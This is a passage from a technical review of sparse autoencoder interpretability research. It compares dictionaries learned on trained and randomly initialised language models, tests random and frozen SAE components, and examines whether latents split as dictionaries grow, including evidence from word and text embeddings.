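Some of the sample latents fire on only one token, which the averages don't show. In layer 28 of the version that keeps its trained embeddings, one latent fires on the ampersand, with a token entropy of zero and an AUROC of 1.000. In layer 24 of the fully re-randomised version, another fires on "vegetables", with an entropy of zero and an AUROC of 0.960.

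A latent in layer 20 of the trained model fires on pieces of names such as Dunham, Jolie and Colman. The explainer describes it as "initial or partial segments of personal names, specifically surnames". Its entropy is 0.639, the second highest of the 16 trained latents, but its AUROC is still 0.900. A description of this latent has to state what the tokens have in common, because a list of them would be too long.

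For many latents of the random versions, a scorer needs only a list of words to do well at fuzzing. The explanation for one latent in layer 12 lists "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog", followed by an attempt at a common theme. It scores 0.915, although the words have nothing obvious in common and the model has not learned anything about them.

Across all the layers of Pythia-6.9B, Heap and colleagues found that token entropy rises with depth in the trained version. In the random versions it stays low throughout, and it is high everywhere in the control. The relation between entropy and score also differs:

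- In the random versions, latents with higher entropy tend to have lower scores. Once a latent fires on many tokens, the explainer can rarely say what they share.
- In the trained version this relation is weaker, because some latents have both high entropy and a high score.
- In the control, entropy is high, scores are low and there is no visible relation between them.

Only the trained version had latents that were both broad and well explained. This result agrees with the judgement that Bricken and colleagues made by eye, and it rests on a measure that other researchers can repeat. It also shows why the average score is misleading. The random versions score well because most of their latents are easy to explain. The trained model has easy latents too, particularly in early layers, but it also has harder ones that the explainer gets right only some of the time.

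### What token entropy cannot detect

Token entropy depends on which tokens a latent fires on, but not on how often the latent stays off when those tokens appear. This weakness matters for feature splitting because a latent that fires on every "the" and one that fires on "the" only in mathematical text both have zero entropy, although the second requires the model to carry information about the context.

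The trained version of Pythia-6.9B has latents of this second kind. One in layer 8 fires on "you", with an entropy of 0.057 and an AUROC of 0.962. In four of the five passages printed for it, "you" comes soon after an opening such as "In addition," or "First,", which suggests the latent depends on the word's position in the sentence. Entropy alone does not distinguish it from the latent for "vegetables". Another latent in the same layer has an entropy of 0.097, and its examples all seem to come from narrative fiction.

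Entropy therefore underestimates what training adds. A hundred latents that each fire on "the" in a different kind of text would all have entropy as low as a single latent that fires on every "the". For the same reason, the low entropy of the random versions' latents doesn't prove that they fire on their tokens in every context. Random attention leaves traces of earlier tokens in each activation, and an SAE could in principle use these to divide one token among several latents. Measuring the share of a token's occurrences on which each latent fires would show whether this happens. Heap and colleagues call their entropy analysis preliminary and say that it does not measure abstractness directly.

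### Why random layers keep tokens recognisable

A random network might be expected to scramble its input. Heap and colleagues explain why it need not, beginning with a single random matrix. Suppose that an input $x$ is a sum of a few directions out of many, plus a little noise:

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon.$$

The columns of $D$ are the directions, and $z$ is a list of strengths, most of them zero or close to it. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

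$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon.$$

The strengths $z$ are the same as before, but the directions have changed from the columns of $D$ to those of $WD$. An SAE has to learn the directions in either case, so it can still find latents that fire on the same inputs as long as $W$ doesn't map different directions close together.

The simplest way to apply this to a transformer is to treat each token as one such direction. At the embedding layer, $z$ then has a single non-zero entry, for the token at that position. Each random layer adds to the residual stream, but much of what the MLPs add also depends on the token at that position, so occurrences of the same token can stay close together. This would explain the latents for "vegetables" and the ampersand in layers 24 and 28.

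Real layers contain non-linear steps as well as matrices. To see what these steps do, Heap and colleagues generated points from three sparse features in two dimensions, which form a star, and passed them through a small random MLP. The star's arms were still there afterwards, with fewer points between them. The random network seemed to have sharpened the structure as well as preserved it.

In a larger follow-up test, they generated artificial data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time, and passed it through a random two-layer MLP. For comparison, they used Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread, which has no sparse features. They fitted SAEs to the MLP's inputs and outputs and measured how sparse the latents could be at a given reconstruction quality.

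Before the MLP, the SAEs needed much less activity to reconstruct the data with sparse features than to reconstruct the noise. After the MLP, the difference was small because the outputs were fairly sparse for both inputs, so the random MLP appears to give sparse structure even to noise. Word vectors also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random MLP.

Both effects could therefore contribute to the results on Pythia, and Heap and colleagues leave open which is larger. The noise control offers some evidence, since it also passes Gaussian noise through MLPs, though trained ones, and its latents are uninterpretable. Sparse structure that a network adds to noise may thus help an SAE reconstruct the activations, but there is no reason to expect that structure to correspond to words. The high auto-interpretability scores probably depend on the first effect, the preservation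 of token identity.

### A different result for chess

Trained and random models differ more clearly on chess. Heap and colleagues cite Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), who fitted SAEs to transformers that process records of chess games. The SAEs recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from ones with random weights.

Heap and colleagues attribute the contrast to the data. Many concepts in language are rare and marked by particular tokens, as in their example, "serendipitous." A random network that preserves the sparse structure of its input will therefore preserve something meaningful. Useful concepts in chess need not be rare or marked by a single token. For example, a knight fork occurs when one knight attacks two pieces at once, and whether the board contains a fork depends on where all the pieces stand.

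The studies differ in their tests as well as their data. In chess, researchers can define features by the state of the board, such as whether there is a knight on f3, and check whether a latent matches them. To represent such a feature, a model has to track the moves, which a random model hasn't learned to do. In auto-interpretability, any description that fits is acceptable, including a list of words. If researchers tested language models only on properties that depend on a whole passage, trained models might outperform random ones just as clearly as in chess. We therefore can't tell from these studies how much of the difference is due to chess and how much to the stricter test.

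### What similar scores prove

Korznikov and colleagues list the Pythia results among the documented limitations of SAEs, under the heading of spurious features. Heap and colleagues are more cautious, pointing out that a random network still performs a basic computation that preserves or amplifies the sparse structure of its input, and that an SAE may be describing this computation faithfully.

The second reading fits the evidence better. When the word "vegetables" appears, a random model's activation contains a trace of a vector for that word, and the SAE correctly recovers it. But neither the latent nor its high score shows that the model has learned anything about vegetables. If trained and untrained models produce similar average scores, the average is not evidence of learning.

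Trained and untrained dictionaries may still differ, and Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim the two are alike. A latent that is both broad and well explained can still be good evidence of learning, because the random versions had no clear examples of one. New token-specific latents in a larger dictionary, however, can be explained without learned computation. A split between algebra and geometry is harder to get from random weights, because both kinds of text use many of the same tokens, so the latents would have to depend on the surrounding passage.

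### Random parts in the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues (2026) introduced randomness into the SAE instead of the model to find out which scores require an SAE to have learned the right directions. Their results show how far a researcher can trust the scores, but not what training contributes to the activations, because the language models were all fully trained.

The first experiment used artificial data with known features. The researchers drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and generated activations with 20 of them active on average. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, differ from TopK mainly in how they limit the number of active latents or organise the dictionary. They explained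 about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, had latents close to only 3 of the 3,200 directions.

Features in real text vary widely in frequency, so in a second setting the researchers varied feature frequency from about 1 in 300,000 inputs to 1 in 16. All four kinds of SAE explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The features occurred independently, so nesting does not explain these results. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations well with directions other than the ones that generated them, and which directions it finds depends heavily on frequency. Both points count against treating a dictionary as a list of what a model has learned.

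The second experiment used activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B. Besides fully trained SAEs, the researchers trained three restricted kinds:

- A frozen decoder has random directions that never change, and only the encoder learns.
- A frozen encoder has random encoder vectors. These largely determine which inputs activate each latent, while the SAE learns the thresholds and the decoder.
- A soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and can turn each one only until its cosine with the starting direction falls to 0.8.

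They compared the SAEs on reconstruction and two tasks. In sparse probing, a simple classifier has to detect a concept, such as the sentiment or language of a text, from the single most useful latent. Guessing gives 0.50. In causal editing, they transfer some latents from one word to another and check how the model's answers change. For example, a good edit of "Paris" with latents from "Tokyo" would make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each frozen part, it gives the better of two random starts.

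| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Most of the table does not support Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the restricted SAEs match the fully trained ones. Across both models and all the restricted kinds, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, with only three runs of each SAE. The SAEs with a frozen decoder or frozen encoder do better than one might expect from random parts, but they are clearly worse than the fully trained SAEs on reconstruction and usually worse on probing and editing.

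The near-tie in auto-interpretability reported earlier, 0.87 against 0.90, comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which is less random than it sounds. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. The turned direction can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any direction perpendicular to it. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature. The SAE can therefore choose $u$ to point almost exactly along a feature, and the latent's direction will have a cosine of about 0.6 with it. Its encoder is also free to learn which inputs should activate the latent, and auto-interpretability measures nothing else. A tighter limit leaves less room for this. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, the learned part shrinks from 0.6 to 0.31. Explained variance then fell to 0.69, but probing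 and editing fell only to 0.64 and 0.68, so the freedom to turn doesn't explain all of the good results.

The frozen encoder is more informative about interpretability, because a random vector largely determines when each latent fires. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Random directions in a trained model's activations therefore sometimes pick out passages that a language model can describe. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the probing results are similar because, among tens of thousands of latents, a few will line up with a broad concept by chance.

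### Where learned dictionaries clearly win

Chance helps less when a task requires many fine distinctions at once, as in *symbolic matching*, which means finding an item's counterpart in a different notation or database. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) used SAEs on 12 such tasks in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*. One task is to take a mathematical statement written for the proof checker Lean and find the same statement among hundreds written for another proof checker.

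Their method passes each item through Gemma-2-9B and records which of an SAE's 131,072 latents fire. It gives rare latents more weight and ranks the candidates by how similar their weighted latents are. For comparison, the researchers replaced the learned dictionary with a random one of the same size and sparsity but kept the weighting. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

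| Task | Random dictionary, weighted | Learned dictionary, unweighted | Learned dictionary, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean to Isabelle | 0.865 | 0.882 | 0.961 |
| Lean to HOL Light | 0.349 | 0.493 | 0.898 |
| Lean to Metamath | 0.146 | 0.095 | 0.661 |
| Chinese to English terms | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.754 |
| Mouse to human anatomy | 0.788 | 0.801 | 0.886 |

The weighted learned dictionary beat the random one on every task. Among the three Lean tasks, the gap was about 0.1 for Isabelle, whose notation looks much like Lean's, and more than 0.5 for HOL Light and Metamath, whose notations look very different. Similar notation helps any representation of the text, but when the notations differ, the method needs latents for what the statements are about, and the random dictionary lacks them. The random dictionary also did worse than the model's activations used directly.

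This result depends on weighting latents by rarity. Without the weighting, the learned dictionary did worse than the weighted random one on several tasks, including Metamath and the Chinese terms, because a few latents fire on almost everything. One, for "mathematical or programming notation", fires on 99% of the tokens in a large collection of text, and it was among the five largest contributions to 99% of the unweighted matches that Yang and colleagues examined. The useful information is in the rare latents, which may also help explain why Korznikov and colleagues saw such small gaps on probing, where the concepts were broad, such as sentiment and language.

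Wider dictionaries also helped on some tasks. With about the same number of active latents, the score for matching Lean to HOL Light rose from 0.82 with 16,000 latents to 0.94 with a million, while the score for Metamath levelled off at about 65,000 latents. Some of the finer distinctions in a wide dictionary therefore carry usable information about a text's content. The random dictionary was applied to the same trained model, so the comparison shows that the SAE found real structure in the activations, but not whether that structure depends on the model's training. Running the same matching test on an untrained copy of Gemma would help answer this, because latents for individual words should be of little use for matching notations that share few words.

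## Do dictionaries of untrained transformers split as they grow?

No published study seems to have followed individual latents from a small dictionary to a larger one on an untrained transformer, so the evidence is indirect. Given the size of the vocabulary, a wider dictionary would probably gain mostly latents for rarer tokens, and might also split common tokens by context. Average scores barely change with width, which could happen with a lot of splitting or none. A comparison between a trained model and an untrained copy suggests that large groups of near-identical latents are rare without training, although small groups could be common.

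### What would count as a split

A direct test would fit a small and a large dictionary to the same random model and match their latents. The weights must be the same because a new random draw gives every token a new vector. A latent in the small dictionary has split if several latents in the large one point in similar directions and each activates on a different part of the text that activates the original latent.

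*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares dictionaries of different sizes on text embeddings from a trained model. It matches each latent in the larger dictionary to the latent in the smaller one whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity with it. This method gives every latent a match, even an entirely new one, and some matched pairs had little in common in meaning or activation. A test for splitting therefore has to compare when the latents fire as well as their directions.

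The test also needs a baseline. Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries of the same size differ if they start from different random weights, so some latents will lack a good match for reasons unrelated to width. As a comparison from trained models, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites earlier work in which only a third of the latents represented new concepts after the dictionary doubled in size. The others represented concepts similar to those in the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely.

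### More tokens than latents

Pythia-160M has activations of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. The table compares the vocabulary size with four dictionary sizes. Its last column assumes that a token's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, which is roughly true of natural text.

| Expansion factor | Latents | Tokens per latent | Share of text covered if the most common tokens had one latent each |
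|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12,288 | 4.1 | 88% |
| 32 | 24,576 | 2.0 | 94% |
| 64 | 49,152 | 1.0 | Almost 100% |
| 128 | 98,304 | 0.5 | 100%, with about 48,000 latents to spare |

These figures lead to predictions that nobody seems to have tested. At expansion factors below 64, there are more tokens than latents, so some tokens have to share latents. At 128, every token could have its own latent, and the remaining latents could divide tokens by context.

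However, sharing does not necessarily lead to splits. Suppose four tokens have perpendicular unit vectors, and the SAE has one latent for all of them. If the latent points midway between the four, its cosine with each is 0.5, and it removes a quarter of each token's squared error. If it points along one token's vector, it removes all of that token's error and none of the others'. Both directions remove the same total error when the tokens are equally common. Otherwise, pointing along the most common token's vector removes more.

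Random embeddings are almost perpendicular, so a small dictionary may have latents only for common tokens. It could approximate each rare token using the latents whose directions are closest to its embedding. With 12,288 random directions and 32 active latents, this would recover about 40% of the squared length of a rare token's embedding.

Widening the dictionary would then add latents for rare tokens without splitting existing ones, and these new latents would have no recognisable parent. If a latent instead lay midway between four tokens, its four children would be recognisable, because each would have a cosine of 0.5 with it, far above the best chance match among 12,288 directions, which is about 0.14.

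SAEs sometimes group unrelated tokens. Heap and colleagues found a latent for "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog" in a dictionary for Pythia-6.9B that has about five latents for every token, so a shortage of latents can't be the only reason for such groups. Splits between tokens should be more common when a random model keeps its trained embeddings, because a single latent can then cover related words well until the dictionary is large enough to separate them.

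An expansion factor of 64 is not a sharp threshold, because common tokens could also split by context well before every rare token has a latent. Under the same assumption about frequency, the most common token appears 12,288 times as often as the token at rank 12,288. Suppose a new latent improves the reconstruction of one in a hundred occurrences of the most common token. It needs to remove only 0.8% of the squared length on those occurrences to match the benefit of a latent for the rarer token. The faint traces of earlier words that random attention leaves might be enough for that.

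The sample latents that Heap and colleagues print for Pythia-6.9B give a hint about whether latents separate a word's different contexts, since that dictionary has latents to spare. Before training, one latent fires on "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical training devices and Asics shoes. Another fires on "papers", whether the word refers to abrasive paper, academic papers or driving documents. In the fully re-randomised version, a latent for "Stark" fires on Starkville, "Stark Raving Solutions" and Tony Stark. In the trained model, however, a layer 8 latent fires on "Development", and all three of its printed passages contain the phrase "Economic Development".

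These passages are among those that activate each latent most strongly, so they should not mix meanings this way if the latent is devoted to one meaning of its token. The random latents apparently don't divide their tokens by meaning. But three passages per latent is a very small sample, and a random network might divide tokens by something else, such as the preceding word.

### What the width sweep measured

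Heap and colleagues varied the dictionary size on Pythia-160M across all four expansion factors in the table, with 16 or 32 active latents. The trained, random and control versions kept their relative order throughout. Heap and colleagues did not match latents between sizes, so their results show how aggregate scores change with dictionary size, but not whether a latent in a smaller dictionary splits into several in a larger one.

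Average explanation scores can stay stable even when many latents split. If a latent for four unrelated words splits into four latents, one for each word, explanations that list the words can score well both before and after. A latent for "the" in one kind of text could also score about as well as a latent for every "the", if its explanation mentions the context.

In a more extreme test on Pythia-1B, the auto-interpretability score depended little on dictionary width. With an expansion factor of 2 and four active latents, the smaller dictionary had 4,096 latents, or about one for every twelve tokens in the vocabulary. It reconstructed the activations clearly less well than the standard dictionary of 131,072 latents, but its auto-interpretability scores were similar. If the score hardly changes when the dictionary becomes 32 times larger, researchers can't use it to tell whether latents split.

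Researchers could run the missing test for splitting in untrained transformers on the dictionaries from the Pythia-160M sweep, as long as each random version of the model had the same weights at every dictionary width. They could match the 98,304 latents of the largest dictionary to the 12,288 of the smallest and count how many latents in the largest have a parent in the smallest.

### How evenly the directions are spread

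Some researchers look for signs of splitting within a single dictionary. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) treats similar decoder directions as a sign of splitting, because latents that split from the same parent often point in similar directions. But in its experiments, dictionaries with fewer live latents had more similar directions on average, the opposite of what one would expect if smaller dictionaries split less. The paper suggests that sparsity, or how well the language model performs with the SAE in place, may affect similarity more than the number of latents does.

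The measure would also miss splits between tokens in a random model. The token vectors are nearly perpendicular, so if a latent that covered several tokens split, the resulting latents would not resemble one another. Splits by context would be easier to detect, because all the latents for "the" would share most of the vector for "the".

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) compared trained and untrained models using a different measure of dictionary geometry. The research group EleutherAI had released SAEs for ten layers of SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, and for the same layers of a randomly initialised copy. Both sets of SAEs were trained with the same recipe on the same text, so any systematic difference between them should come from the model's training.

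The measure depends on leverage, which is a number for each latent. If $w_i$ is a latent's direction, scaled to length one, and $W$ is the matrix with all $n$ directions as columns, its leverage is

$$h_i = w_i^\top (WW^\top)^{-1} w_i .$$

A latent's leverage is 1 when no combination of the other latents can reproduce its direction. It is close to 0 when the others can reproduce its direction with small coefficients, as happens in a crowded part of the space. The leverages always add up to $d$, the width of the activations.

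Borobia and colleagues combine the leverages into a ratio:

$$R_{\text{geom}} = \frac{d}{n(n-d)}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{h_i} - n\right).$$

For a linear readout, the ratio is the lowest average interference between latents possible with the given dictionary, divided by the lowest possible with any dictionary of the same size. It equals 1 when all latents have the same leverage and is higher otherwise.

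The ratio detects crowding only when it is uneven. For example, with four latents in two dimensions, two along each axis, every leverage is 1/2 and the ratio is 1, even though each latent has an exact duplicate. If three point along one axis and one along the other, the leverages are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1, and the ratio is 1.5.

The next table gives the ratio for each pair of SmolLM2 dictionaries. All of them have 36,864 latents for activations of 576 numbers.

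| Layer | Untrained copy | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0038 | 1.0512 |
| 3 | 1.0045 | 1.0105 |
| 6 | 1.0057 | 1.0216 |
| 9 | 1.0061 | 1.0207 |
| 12 | 1.0063 | 1.0302 |
| 15 | 1.0063 | 1.1160 |
| 18 | 1.0064 | 1.1351 |
| 21 | 1.0063 | 1.0253 |
| 24 | 1.0065 | 1.0355 |
| 27 | 1.0065 | 1.0319 |

The trained model has the higher ratio at every layer. The amount by which its ratio exceeds 1 is about twice the untrained copy's at layer 3 and 21 times the untrained copy's at layer 18. Borobia and colleagues conclude that this excess reflects what the model learned, because fitting an SAE to the untrained copy didn't produce it. Comparisons with random weights, including this one, cannot separate learned co-occurrence from other learned computation.

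The untrained dictionaries are only approximately back at the minimum, although the researchers describe them as being there. A dictionary of the same shape made of random directions has a ratio of 1.0001, and its leverages vary only about a tenth as much as those of the untrained copy. The text, the architecture and the SAE objective therefore have a small effect on the dictionary even when the transformer is untrained.

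### What leverage can reveal about splits

A dictionary with even leverage can still contain clusters of split latents, as the example with duplicates shows, but only a limited number of large ones. In an otherwise random dictionary with the same shape as those for SmolLM2, a group of 100 latents with exactly the same direction would raise the ratio by about 0.0026. The untrained copy's excess is at most 0.0065, which is enough for two such groups. A group of 20 would add only about 0.00004, so there could be more than a hundred groups of that size.

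This counts against one possible outcome, in which an SAE on an untrained model splits many common tokens into a hundred or more nearly identical latents each. Bricken and colleagues found a hundred or more latents for "the" in a trained model. Smaller families of latents could still be common in the untrained copy, and so could larger families whose members point in less similar directions.

Uneven leverage does not prove splitting either. Latents may be crowded because a trained model's activations vary more in some directions than in others, and distinct features can share a crowded region without having split from a common parent.

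The ratio also barely changes with width in SAEs on the trained Pythia-160M, where one might expect it to grow. Borobia and colleagues report ratios of 1.067 with about 4,000 latents, 1.075 with 32,768 and 1.073 with 65,536. Over the same range, the standard deviation of the leverages divided by their mean rose from 0.28 to 0.47. The ratio depends mainly on the lowest leverages, so it can stay flat while the others spread out. There are no matching measurements across widths for an untrained Pythia-160M.

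Across 24 SAEs for trained models, the ratio ranges from 1.0055 to 1.2018. The lowest value, from the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B, falls within the range of SmolLM2's untrained copy. So a low ratio alone does not identify an untrained model, and the evidence for an effect of training comes from comparing SmolLM2 with its untrained copy.

That evidence is limited to one small model and its untrained copy, the only such pair the researchers knew of. The analysis also includes dead latents, which never fire but still have a direction. If more latents died on the untrained copy and stayed near their random starting directions, they would push its ratio towards 1. Checking this would require running text through both models, but the researchers analysed only the decoder matrices.

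SmolLM2's vocabulary is about as large as Pythia's, so its dictionaries also have fewer latents than the vocabulary has tokens. They can't show what happens when an untrained model's dictionary has more latents than tokens.

### Does training change which activations are close together?

A broad latent can cover a group of inputs efficiently only if their activations point in similar directions. If training changes which activations are similar, trained and untrained dictionaries should divide the text differently, even if both split. Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026) measured this change without using SAEs in *To Align or Not To Align*.

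The experiment used language models to process 1,024 captions and vision models to process the matching images. For each caption or image, the overlap between two models was the share of its ten nearest neighbours that appeared in both models' lists. Chance alone would give an overlap of about 0.01. The experiment also included three random versions of each model, made with different seeds.

| Models compared | Overlap for text | Overlap for images |
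|---|---|---|
| Random versions within a family | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.72 to 0.89 |
| Random versions from different families | About 0.35 | About 0.54 |
| Trained and random versions | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.09 to 0.28 |

Similar models that are untrained and have random weights produce many of the same neighbours. The input and the architecture must therefore have a large influence on which activations are close, whatever the random weights. For text, captions that share words are the most likely to be neighbours, because shared words contribute the same vectors.

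Training then replaces most of these neighbours. Only 20% to 40% of a caption's ten nearest neighbours are the same in trained and random language models. The true change may be larger, because Gröger and colleagues chose the layers that agreed best for each pair of models. A trained model's dictionary is therefore unlikely to merely repeat the divisions already available in a random model.

The contrast is less clear for text than for images. The neighbours in random language models from different families overlap by about 0.35, which is within the range of overlaps between trained and random versions, so changing the architecture can alter the neighbours about as much as training does. Some of the initial structure may also survive training. Across 42 pairs of language-model families, the overlap between random versions correlated at 0.91 with the overlap between trained versions.

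These neighbours are whole captions, with activations averaged over all their tokens, whereas an SAE receives one token's activation at a time. Repeating the measurement on single tokens would be more relevant to splitting. In a random model, most neighbours of an activation for "papers" should be other occurrences of "papers". In the later layers of a trained model, more of the neighbours should be different words with a similar use. A dictionary could then have a broad latent for those words that splits as the dictionary grows.

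## Do dictionaries of word and text embeddings split?

Dictionaries fitted to text embeddings do split as they grow, so splitting does not require the intermediate layers of a next-token predictor. Many of their latents persist, however, and a general latent that fades at one size can return at a larger one. The evidence on word vectors is less direct. Sparse dictionaries of word vectors contain fine topics that group into broader ones, but the main studies did not follow latents from a small dictionary to a large one. It is harder to say whether splitting requires learning, because almost all the embeddings in these studies are learned.

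### Four kinds of embedding

An embedding can represent a single token or a whole text. Search engines use text embeddings, which give each passage one vector, to find passages with similar meanings. The table shows what a split could reflect in each kind of embedding.

| Vectors | Where their values come from | What a split could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Random token vectors | A random draw for each token | The SAE objective and chance |
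| Word vectors such as GloVe | Counts of which words occur near each other | Also co-occurrence statistics |
| A language model's embedding matrix | Training to predict the next token | Also anything about a token that helps the model's later layers |
| Text embeddings | A whole trained network that processes the passage | Also context and other learned computation |

The random vectors are the only ones that aren't learned. GloVe vectors are learned from co-occurrence counts alone, so they are the best for separating the statistics of text from whatever else a language model learns.

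The first three kinds give each token the same vector in every context, so a dictionary fitted to them cannot have one latent for "the" in mathematics and another for "the" in fiction. Researchers also usually include each vector only once in the dictionary's training data, so common words count no more than rare ones. Context and token frequency, two possible reasons for splitting in a transformer's activations, are therefore mostly absent. The remaining kind of splitting divides a group of words into smaller groups.

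### Topics and word senses

Researchers were fitting sparse dictionaries to word vectors long before they applied SAEs to language models. They mostly used sparse coding, which has the same aim as an SAE but replaces the encoder with an optimiser that finds the active latents for each vector separately. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reviews this history. In 2012, Murphy and colleagues applied a form of sparse coding to vectors computed from co-occurrence statistics. In their word intrusion test, people saw several words that scored highly on one dimension and one that did not, and tried to pick out the intruder. They succeeded 92% of the time with the sparse vectors and 46% with ordinary ones. In 2017, Subramanian and colleagues used an autoencoder much like today's TopK SAEs on GloVe and similar vectors.

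In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) used a loss very close to that of a standard SAE. They turned 300-dimensional GloVe vectors into vectors with 3,000 entries, 91% of them zero. Across four types of word vector, accuracy on the intrusion test rose from 57% to 71%. One dimension of their sparse vectors had "fracture", "breathing", "wound", "tissue" and "relief" among its top words.

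Faruqui and colleagues also varied the width of the GloVe dictionary from 300 to 6,000 and measured how well the sparse vectors worked in tasks such as sentiment classification. Average performance rose up to a width of 3,000 and then began to decline. Finer distinctions in word vectors seem to be useful only up to a point, although a wider dictionary can keep reducing the reconstruction error. They did not match dimensions between widths, so the gain could come from splits or from entirely new topics.

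Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, looked for the senses of ambiguous words. They first changed the text itself. They picked two unrelated words, treated every occurrence of either as the same new word, and computed a vector for it. The result was close to a weighted sum of the two original vectors:

$$v_{\text{new}} \approx \alpha v_1 + \beta v_2 .$$

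The new vector had an average cosine of 0.97 with the plane containing $v_1$ and $v_2$. The weight $\alpha$ of the more common word was about 1. The weight $\beta$ of the rarer word fell only with the logarithm of the frequency ratio, so a rare sense still contributed noticeably to the vector. Because only the text changed, this experiment shows directly that word use can put several components into one vector.

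To recover such components from real words, the researchers applied sparse coding to about 60,000 word vectors with 300 dimensions, computed from Wikipedia. They represented each word with at most five directions, which they call atoms of discourse. For "tie", the words nearest to the five atoms include "trousers", "season", "scoreline", "wires" and "operatic". The first four match real uses of "tie". The last looks like a mistake, and the researchers say such mistakes are common for the fifth atom. The vector for "tie" combines all these atoms at once, so this is a decomposition of one word and not feature splitting.

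Arora and colleagues settled on a dictionary of about 2,000 atoms by repeating the sparse coding from different random starts. Many atoms reappeared, and merging the duplicates from two runs left a dictionary of about the same size. They discarded about 100 atoms that had no clear meaning. Agreement between runs is a sensible reason to stop at 2,000, but the vectors may still contain finer distinctions. The researchers found the atoms too coarse to represent word senses, and the lexical database WordNet lists far more senses than there are atoms.

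The first version of their paper also includes a test for broader groups, which the final 2018 version leaves out. Atoms for jazz, rock, classical and country music resemble each other more than they resemble atoms about mathematics. The researchers therefore applied sparse coding again, to the atoms themselves, using a dictionary of 200 directions with at most two active per atom. Some of the resulting "meta-atoms" represented broad fields such as biology and chemistry, and the atom for biochemistry was roughly a sum of those two.

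Grouping atoms into meta-atoms is close to feature splitting in reverse. If fine topics share a broader direction, a small dictionary could have one latent for music where a larger one has several for its genres. But the 200 meta-atoms were fitted to the atoms, not to the words, so the experiment does not show that a dictionary of 200 latents for words would find the same groups. The groups also don't form a tree, since biochemistry belongs to two of them. The word vectors came from co-occurrence statistics alone, so the atoms and their groups can arise without a transformer. The next section covers theories of why co-occurrence would produce such groups.

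### GloVe vectors and random vectors

A sparse dictionary can find apparent patterns in noise, so it helps to compare word vectors with random ones. Heap and colleagues trained standard SAEs on 400,000 GloVe vectors and on Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance, which is much like an untrained embedding matrix. They varied the L1 penalty and recorded how much variance an SAE could explain at each level of sparsity.

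The SAEs reconstructed the GloVe vectors more sparsely than noise matched only in mean and variance, but the gap was smaller than for artificial data built from known sparse features. Word vectors therefore have some sparse structure beyond their mean and variance, though less than data made to fit an SAE's assumptions. Part of the gap between the GloVe vectors and the noise might come from simple correlations between dimensions, which the noise does not reproduce.

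As with the artificial data, a random MLP made both the word vectors and the noise easier to reconstruct sparsely, so easy reconstruction after random layers is weak evidence of structure in the words. The researchers also trained SAEs on Pythia's embedding matrices but plotted only the GloVe results, so we can't tell from the paper whether embeddings trained for next-token prediction have more sparse structure than GloVe's co-occurrence vectors.

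The experiment compares sparsity at different penalties, not dictionaries of different sizes, so it doesn't show whether the latents of a GloVe dictionary split. It does show that GloVe vectors contain something other than noise for a dictionary to describe.

### Splits in scientific abstracts

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, from August 2024, compares latents across dictionary sizes. The researchers used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small to turn 272,000 astrophysics paper abstracts and 153,000 machine learning paper abstracts into vectors of 1,536 numbers, then trained separate TopK SAEs on each set. The main comparison is between dictionaries with 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents, of which 16, 32 and 64 respectively can be active at once. Because size and sparsity change together, either could cause a difference between these dictionaries.

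When the researchers matched latents across sizes by decoder direction, the astrophysics dictionaries gave three different patterns:

- A latent for O-type stars, which are very hot and bright, recurs in all three dictionaries with cosines above 0.98. Each dictionary has only one latent in this direction.
- A latent for periodicity also recurs, but more specific latents join it as the dictionary grows. One for "Quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars" appears only in the largest dictionary.
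- A latent for luminous blue variables (LBVs), a type of unstable star, recurs too. In the largest dictionary, it is also the closest match for latents about Lyman-break galaxies (LBGs) and Lemaître-Tolman-Bondi (LTB) models, which describe a universe with uneven density.

The researchers present periodicity as a standard case of splitting, but it differs from the base64 example because the general latent remains alongside the specific ones. To find out whether the general latent has split in the stricter sense, one would have to check whether it still fires on abstracts about blazars.

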